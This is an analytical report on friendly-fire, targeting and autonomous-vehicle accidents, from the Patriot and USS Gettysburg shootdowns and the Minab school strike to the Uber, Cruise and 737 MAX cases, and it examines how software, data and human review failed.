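In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

This time the crucial mistake was in the software, which classified a real aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. When the pilot began to descend, the aircraft's flight path met the programmed criteria for such a missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The battery queried the aircraft, got no reply and displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile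 coming straight at the crew. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

On the Vincennes, a closer look at the screen would have revealed the altitude error. The Patriot crew could have studied theirs for the whole minute and still seen an incoming missile. Other checks might have worked:

- **The Tornado's transponder.** It had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The likeliest cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Procedures existed for returning without IFF, but the crew had to know that theirs had failed. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off.
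- **The battery's codes.** The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- **Contact with headquarters.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- **Waiting.** The Tornado's path was about to change, and the software would then probably have reclassified it. But the army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system.

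These safeguards were not fully independent. The board thought the poor communications might also explain why the battery lacked the codes, in which case one missing shipment weakened two checks.

Two more incidents followed, according to *Machine Failing*. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery in response, without casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In that case the information was wrong from the start. Pulses from several Patriot radars placed close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks", the paths of ballistic missiles that did not exist.

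A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. *Machine Failing* recounts that the task force found Patriot's IFF performed poorly and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the problem, which training exercises had already exposed. It recommended giving operators more control. The Army Research Laboratory set out to study how alert Patriot crews were, but after reviewing 20 years of the system's development it warned against blaming the crews too much. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, and his colleague Anna Mares traced the crews' apparent failings to decisions that developers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Their view casts doubt on the task force's remedy. More control would have been of limited use to the Tornado battery's crew, who had a minute to act and little to check the software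 against.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the night of 21 December, Houthi forces fired drones and cruise missiles at the ships after US aircraft had struck targets in Yemen. The Gettysburg mistook two returning F/A-18 fighters for cruise missiles. Air Force Times, working from the navy's investigation, reports that the ship fired a missile at each of them between 11:25 and 11:26 pm, Greenwich time. The first destroyed a jet whose crew had just ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

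Several systems that could have identified the jets were faulty. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation on most of them. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, added details in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Eyer wrote in February 2025, before the navy released the file, and relied on unnamed sources, so his details are less certain.

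| Equipment | Purpose | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | Queries aircraft and displays their replies | Intermittent faults: out-of-date replies on screen, encrypted replies missing, replies not matched to shared tracks | Investigation, quoted by TWZ |
| Link 16 | Lets ships and aircraft exchange data, including each aircraft's report of its own position and identity | Degraded for weeks, with a problem in the position reports; down from about 6 pm until just after 9 pm | Investigation, reported by TWZ and Air Force Times |
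| Cooperative Engagement Capability | Combines radar data from several ships and aircraft | Down, and the ship had not reported it | Eyer in Station HYPO |
| Ship's main radar | Tracks aircraft and missiles | Working, but the crew had reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed | TWZ |
| E-2D Hawkeye | Watches the airspace from above with its own radar | Radar problems | TWZ |

The long Link 16 outage had ended more than two hours before the ship fired, so it cannot explain the mistake on its own. Missing position reports and IFF replies are more likely causes.

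The ship's system labelled the jets "unknown", and the crew decided that they were missiles. A new team had taken over while the jets were flying back. According to The Washington Times (2025), its members did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

Those beliefs made a missing reply seem like far stronger evidence of a missile than it was. Suppose that, before any query, the odds that a contact is a missile are 1 to 20, and that missiles never reply. If friendly aircraft fail to reply 1% of the time, a missing reply multiplies the odds by 100, to 5 to 1. If faulty equipment loses half of the friendly replies, a missing reply only doubles the odds, to 1 to 10. A crew that didn't know about the fault would put the chance of a missile at about 83% when it was about 9%.

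In Eyer's account, some of the right information did reach the ship. One operator received a valid friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. Another recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the software. Eyer says that the software tended to hold up position reports, electronic-warfare reports and encrypted IFF replies. The IFF replies matter most, because Aegis automatically queries a target before firing and blocks the shot if it gets a valid reply. Losing a reply would have disabled this safeguard as well as misleading the crew. Navy officials later confirmed that IFF software problems affected ships across the fleet, and said they had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis.

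Human decisions also contributed, some of them made long before that night. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the navy cut a joint exercise from ten days to two because of a shortage of refuelling ships. The Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the strike group, and it took no part in planning that night's air strikes. Sailors failed to report the equipment faults properly to their superiors, and the captain then decided to fire.

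After a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," the strike group's watch commander gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches were only about a minute apart, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second. Investigators still concluded that the admiral in charge should have stopped it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the accident, and called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent".

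Crowe had judged Rogers far more kindly, writing that relying on the team was an absolute necessity under such pressure. Both captains acted on false information from their crews. Rogers had less time and was in a gun battle, which may justify the kinder judgment. Even so, the difference shows that an inquiry's verdict on blame is a poor guide to what caused an accident.

### Trust, software and training

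Operators trust automation too much in many experiments, and this may explain the Patriot and Gettysburg accidents better than the Vincennes one. The army had taught the Patriot crew to trust the system, and investigators cited over-reliance on the Gettysburg's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). But the Vincennes crew had accurate altitudes on their consoles and believed a shouting colleague instead. Teaching them to distrust their displays would have made things worse, though they should have been more sceptical of the single IFF reply.

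*Machine Failing*, a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in the *Texas National Security Review*, puts more weight on how the military buys software. Contractors have usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which they fix the requirements, design the system, build it and test it, in that order. Users try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, argued for a display that would show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe had served in combat on ships with similar systems. RCA did not add the display, so operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on paper. After the shootdown, Crowe asked for a very similar display. Patriot offers even stronger evidence, because testers had found that it could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody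 corrected the fault or included it in the crews' training.

The evidence that a different process would prevent such accidents is weaker. Ding's example is the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, whose developers worked closely with its users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. This is a single success, and the software did not have to distinguish friend from enemy in under a minute. In Station HYPO, Eyer writes that the navy rushed the delivery of the Gettysburg's software and did not disclose its serious faults. The lack of disclosure fits Ding's point about poor communication between developers and crews, but frequent updates could make the problem worse if each one arrives with new faults that the crew doesn't know about.

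The navy mainly attributes the Gettysburg incident to poor training. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake. Its summary of the incident does not mention faulty equipment. Training explains less in the other cases. Fogarty rated the Vincennes crew's training as satisfactory, although Crist noted that an inexperienced officer held one key post. The Patriot crew were fully trained, but they had learned to recognise generic threats, not to spot false alarms, so more of the same training would not have saved the Tornado.

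The three explanations are compatible, and the Patriot and Gettysburg cases suggest how they fit together. In both, the people deciding whether to fire didn't know about a fault that someone else knew about. Developers or testers left the fault in place, trainers or the previous watch failed to pass on a warning, and the crew trusted equipment they had no reason to doubt. The Vincennes case fits this pattern less well because the crew had the correct altitude available.

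### The limits of accident inquiries

Inquiries can overturn a convenient first story. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first public account of the Vincennes shootdown with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said that the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor, but Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

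However, investigators have the benefit of hindsight. The Gettysburg investigation, as quoted in The Washington Times, refers to "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets to be friendly. Those clues stand out once the aircraft's identity is known, but the crew had to pick them out during a missile attack. The finding that the crew had enough time may therefore be too harsh.

Evidence is also missing from the official record. Fogarty did not have the airliner's flight recorder, which only Iran could have supplied. The navy redacted much of the Gettysburg file, including many of its conclusions, and withheld the names of those it disciplined. The military was also investigating itself, and *Machine Failing* argues that internal boards tend to avoid the procurement officials who chose the system. Fogarty's 153-page report refers to Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

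The main limitation of official inquiries is that they begin with an accident, so they do not count the occasions when the same equipment and crews performed correctly. *Machine Failing* reports that friendly-fire incidents made up three of Patriot's 12 engagements in the 2003 war, although in the F-16 incident the Patriot only locked on. Even two out of 12 would be an alarming share of engagements, but the risk to a friendly aircraft depends on how many flew past Patriot batteries safely. If 20,000 flights did so, two shootdowns would mean a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per flight. For Aegis, Air Force Times reports that Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. That gives some idea of how often crews faced a real threat, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of friendly aircraft they identified correctly.

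## Case reports: AI-assisted targeting of ground strikes

The best-known error in AI-assisted targeting occurred on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, when a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon investigated but had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from satellite images, videos and anonymous officials. Far less is public than about the air-defence cases, where inquiries drew on radar tapes and the testimony of the people who fired.

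The death toll also differs by source. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. It puts the total between 157 and 168. The day after the strike, Iranian state media reported around 150 dead, and they later gave figures from 168 to 182. The Airwars count is probably the most reliable because it is based on named people, although its researchers could not visit the site.

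### A naval building that became a school

The building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) Navy base. Satellite images show that it was walled off from the base from 2015, had its own entrances by early 2016 and had a play area by 2017, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The New York Times (2026) also found that the nearby watchtowers were gone, there was a sports field on the asphalt and the walls were blue and pink. An image from 1 December 2025 in Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) shows people in front of the building. The school also had a website.

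The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached the commanders. The article also reports that analysts reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. A US official gave Associated Press much the same account.

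The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Each target has an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. For Minab, that was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The New York Times reports that the agency had historically treated Iran's navy as a lower priority than its missiles.

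A separate list of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, might have caught the error. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians, told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date and that cuts to the office had stopped work on updating it.

When the war began, the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the school a military target, and officers at Central Command used that data to create the coordinates for the strike. This is a case of misjudged harm. In some early accounts, one person told the Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong building. But later reports mostly support the explanation that the label was outdated.

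### Warnings about old intelligence

Before the strike, senior commanders received warnings that the intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to three CNN sources cited by Common Dreams. The alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. CNN's Zachary Cohen repeats the account in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

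An alert that a record is old is much weaker evidence that a target is civilian than an alert that the building is a school, but it can be worth investigating even if it is nearly always a false alarm. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 targets carry an old-record alert and that five of those 500 have become civilian buildings. Officers who investigate will find that 99 in 100 alerts are false alarms, and they may start to ignore them. But if each check takes an analyst an hour, 63 analysts could check all 500 targets in a working day and prevent strikes on five civilian buildings. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

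Delay probably also carried less risk than it did for the crew of the Vincennes, who had about four minutes to decide, or the Patriot crew, who had about one. The school could not move, and the United States helped choose the day the war began. Commanders may have had reasons to keep to that day, but they could have left old entries off the first target list.

### What the Maven Smart System does

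The military managed many of its targets in the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The original Project Maven began in 2017 and used computer vision to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. The present system is much broader. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) bases its account of the system largely on a description by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. Commanders can have it list targets of a chosen type, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. It suggests which unit should attack each target, from what direction and with which weapons. After an attack, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

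Maven helps to gather information, analyse it and choose an action. It is a decision-support system, because a person has to approve each strike. According to Stanley, it replaced eight or nine separate systems, and an officer can now identify a target and order an attack on it in the same program. This saves a lot of time, but it may also remove occasions when someone moving data between systems would have looked at it again.

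Maven gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024. Accounts of what Claude does vary. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, on the news site Semafor, that it scans and summarises documents and that the results go into Maven. The New York Times reports that it helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers and does not directly create targets. The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may differ partly in wording, since picking out points of interest for a targeting officer is close to suggesting targets. None of them shows that Claude processed anything about the school.

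It is also unclear whether Maven proposed the school. Klare cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site was added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and set priorities during planning for the campaign. In the same article, a former senior defence official warns against concluding that Maven was involved, because the United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades and the school was probably already among them.

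If Maven did handle the school's entry, it could have worked entirely as designed, placing the building correctly on the map, ranking it sensibly and matching it with a suitable missile. Nobody has reported that Maven misread a picture of the school, so its accuracy at recognising objects in images may not have mattered. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, suggests that the software may have given an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". Whether it did depends on what the officers saw on their screens, which is not public.

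### Human approval at high speed

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Under US procedure, legal advisers review each proposed target and a three-star officer usually approves it. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, though reviewers had longer for each because many worked in parallel and began before the war. But planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks before the war, and three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been rechecked.

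Target vetting is a procedure designed to catch outdated intelligence. The Decoder describes it as optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable for a commander, but it remains unclear whether Central Command used it. Just Security interprets US doctrine more strictly, as requiring officers to confirm a target's current status rather than simply accept a database label. Under either reading, someone should have looked at a recent image of the target.

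The reviewers who did look at the target may have had little chance of noticing the mistake. According to Albergotti, people would normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but someone who did not compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Just Security points out that a lawyer with the same outdated label would also have found nothing wrong. If four reviewers investigated independently and each caught a false label half the time, only one false label in 16 would get past all of them. If they all just read the same database entry, every false label would get past them, no matter how many reviewers were added.

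Speed makes this worse by discouraging independent checks. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. Speed also multiplies mistakes that software did not cause. If one target in 1,000 has a dangerously outdated label, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit one such target about every ten days, and a force that strikes 1,000 a day will hit about one a day.

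### After the missiles

The provincial governor said the strike came at around 10:45 in the morning. Accounts of the next few minutes conflict. Just Security describes three missiles and says the principal had time after the first to move pupils into a prayer room and phone their parents. It asks whether US officers could have reassessed the target before the second missile hit that room. But a father who was waiting at the door told the Washington Post that two more blasts followed the first within five or ten seconds. Other accounts place the phone calls before the attack, when the school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran. If the father is right, the officers had no time to reassess. A media organisation with government ties was present at his interview, and Associated Press could not establish how many munitions hit the school.

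*Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026), which describes the unreleased inquiry, reports that US personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school. The military normally assesses a strike's results in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. Analysts finished these within a week, and their work indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

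Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official said that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources disputed that. The sources also suspected a political motive, because a third-stage review of earlier strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump's claims about their success. The independent investigator reportedly submitted findings in April, and Central Command then kept them for further examination.

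Whatever the reason for the delay, it kept other commanders from learning from the mistake while they were still choosing targets in Iran. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command shared the investigators' interview findings with only a handful of officers.

### Software, people or both

The evidence for the different parts of this story varies a great deal.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
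| The building was a school, separate from the base | Satellite images; the school's website | Established |
| A US missile hit it | Video of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, hitting the base next door; leaked preliminary findings | Very strong, though the US has not formally accepted responsibility |
| An analyst noticed the change in 2019 | Accounts in Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times | Good, but the two may share sources |
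| Commanders bypassed alerts | Three unnamed people who spoke to CNN | Plausible, from one news organisation |
| Reliance on AI contributed | Unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg | Disputed |
| Maven proposed the school | Klare's description of a preliminary assessment | Unclear |

In March, most of the officials who spoke to reporters blamed people. They told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who compile target lists and said that AI would probably not have made such a mistake. An earlier case gives this view some support, because a false record passed through several offices and led to an airstrike without any AI involved. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified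 the site, and the airstrike killed three people.

By September, Bloomberg had reported that the Pentagon's investigation found a chain of failures, including outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises that account. International Business Times UK reported in its headline that the Pentagon blamed the AI system, but its own summary lists reliance on Palantir's software as one of three causes, alongside old intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

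These accounts conflict less than it seems from their headlines. In March, the officials explained where the false label came from, and everyone seems to agree that people left it in the database. The findings Bloomberg described also cover why nobody corrected it in time. Maven may have done what its designers intended, as Palantir says, and officers may still have trusted its output too much. The later account deserves somewhat more weight because its sources could draw on a completed inquiry. But each group has something to protect. Palantir has a product to sell, and a commander who ignored a warning might prefer to blame a database or a program.

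It is harder to assess whether AI could have caught the error. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school, and that software can process far more of this material than people can. The military already had software that compared images for changes, but reviewers normally used it only after they had noticed something odd themselves. Running it on every target might well have exposed the building. However, an analyst had already spotted the change in 2019, and the failure came after that. A program would have done no better than the analyst if its findings had also gone into an unconnected tool.

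Central Command has nevertheless turned to more AI. It has made dozens of changes to the system with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which cites Bloomberg. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the official database. The changes address the failure to notice a school more directly than the reported decision to ignore alerts. If commanders bypassed a warning in February because they were in a hurry, they may also bypass a better one unless it blocks the strike until someone has checked.

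Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks a decision afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made it. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies current practice can speed up such errors. This seems the most useful interpretation of Minab, but the evidence for it is one expert's experience and a handful of leaks.

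### Lavender

At Minab, the wrong label was on a building, and anyone with a recent photograph could have checked it. An Israeli system called Lavender reportedly estimated whether a person was a militant, which is harder to check. *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023.

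According to these officers, developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system then looked for similar patterns among the people of Gaza and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's score. Early in the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved its widespread use after staff checked a sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 90% belonged to the armed groups.

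With an error rate of about 10%, the software would have wrongly marked some 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list. Gaza had more than 2 million inhabitants, so this is a false-positive rate of under 0.2% among civilians. A developer could truthfully report that the software was right about more than 99.8% of civilians, even though about one in ten names on its list was wrong. The missile-launcher example shows the same base-rate problem.

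The 10% figure is imprecise, since a random sample of 300 would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 14%. The larger problem is that the figure depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. The officers said that the army's definition changed over time, and a rate measured under one definition may not hold under another. When the definition was broad, the list included more police and civil defence workers, whose communications resembled those of militants. Others could end up on the list because they shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. The figure also does not measure how many people were killed by mistake, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and many of its strikes also killed relatives and neighbours.

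Human review reportedly did little to catch these errors. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in such roles. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man wrongly marked as a member of an armed group, such as a police officer.

The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. A few days later, The Guardian published footage from February 2023 in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, an Israeli signals-intelligence unit, explained how the unit had used machine learning during fighting in Gaza in 2021 to find unknown militants from a list of known ones.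 The officer also said that people made the decisions. The footage makes the army's denial hard to accept in its broadest form, but it does not confirm the error rate or the 20-second reviews, which still rest on the testimony of Abraham's sources.

### How errors might come to light

In the Minab case, someone could have noticed the error at any time from about 2016, when the school had its own wall and entrances, until the launch. One analyst did notice it, but the note never reached anyone who could cancel the target. An alert then reportedly gave commanders a second chance to catch the error. It concerned the age of the data rather than the school itself, and it did not force them to act, so the strike went ahead. Correct information held somewhere in an organisation therefore adds very little to detectability unless it reaches, in time, a person who has the authority to stop the action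 and is willing to use the information.

With Lavender, there may have been no comparable evidence to find. A photograph cannot show whether a man belongs to Hamas, and the strike kills the person best able to dispute the label. An intelligence service might later learn the truth from captured documents or other sources, but only if it went back and looked. The Minab strike became known because the victims were children in a recognisable building and because Iran had strong reasons to publicise their deaths. Wrongly killing one man at home would attract far less attention. Known cases of bad targeting are therefore likely to include too many conspicuous errors, which makes them a poor sample for judging how such systems usually fail.

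The leaks do not show whether the alert appeared on the school's own entry or was a general warning about the whole list, and the commanders' decision looks much worse in the first case. Nor do they show how many other old entries the commanders approved, or how many of those were correct. Agreement between newspapers is only weak confirmation, since several reporters may have spoken to the same few officials. Computer records could settle some of this, as the data tapes did for the Vincennes. If the targeting software logged who opened the school's entry, what the screen displayed and how long the person looked at it, investigators could tell whether an officer trusted Maven too much or never examined the target at all.

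## Official investigations: factories, mines, aircraft and driverless vehicles

A driverless car's computer records what the sensors detected, how the software labelled it and what the car did next, several times a second. Outsiders have no such log for Minab. Factory robots and mining trucks usually record less, so public accounts of accidents involving them are less reliable.

### Uber, Tempe, 2018

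On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel, but the software had been driving for about 19 minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

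According to the log that NTSB investigators examined, the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system tracked her from then on. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions. But whenever it changed an object's label, it stopped using those positions, and it changed Herzberg's label repeatedly.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
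|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
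| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software relabeled Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no tracking history, and so usually as stationary. If the label lasted slightly longer, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. MITRE's explanation that the programming did not cover jaywalkers is therefore slightly too simple.

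The car still had room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 243 feet away and travelling at 44.8 mph. By a rough calculation, it needed about 140 feet to stop within Uber's limits on automatic braking. By the time the software placed Herzberg in the car's path, only about 75 feet remained.

Then a second design choice took effect. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software held off for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg, and in that situation the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown. It did not allow full braking just to soften a collision. The car hit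 her at 39 mph. If it had braked at its permitted maximum when the pause began, it might have hit her at less than 20 mph, a speed that pedestrians survive far more often. (That estimate ignores the time brakes take to build up force.)

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. Uber could review video of its operators but, according to the NTSB, rarely did. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. This was misjudged harm, because the software had a category for pedestrians and a plan for avoiding them, but its information about this pedestrian was wrong.

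### Cruise, San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of an empty driverless taxi. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran the taxi and hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timeline from Exponent's report and another by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

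The taxi's software missed several chances to avoid the pedestrian. The taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she walked across its lane, because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be clear in time. She then stopped in the next lane, in front of the Nissan. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. After the Nissan hit her, the software lost reliable track of her. She entered the taxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Braking then would have avoided her, but the taxi reacted about half a second later, to an obstacle it could not consistently identify, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

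The taxi stopped within two seconds, with the pedestrian underneath. The car's body had blocked much of the laser sensors' view of the pedestrian, and the software wrongly concluded that something had hit the side of the car. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi set off again to pull over. The routine aims for what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of another crash. The taxi also failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

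The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on its left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement, which made a front wheel spin. The software stopped the taxi in response to the wheel slip but did not recognise that a person was causing it. If the wheel had not slipped, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

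Of the cases in this section, this one shows most clearly how a safety routine can cause a harm that the system does not identify. If the taxi had stayed where it first stopped, it would not have dragged the pedestrian. Exponent found no failed hardware or software, so testing each component against its specification might have revealed nothing wrong. Koopman argues that the taxi had enough evidence of a recent collision with a pedestrian that it should have waited for a remote worker's approval before moving. Exponent agreed that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

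Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and seem to have understood almost at once that it was dragging someone. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise's staff planned to show the officials the full video without explaining it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October.

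### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air Flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people in all. In both, a fixed rule, rather than a machine-learning system, acted on a false reading from a single sensor.

Boeing had added the rule, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It did this only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up. The aircraft had one of these sensors on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

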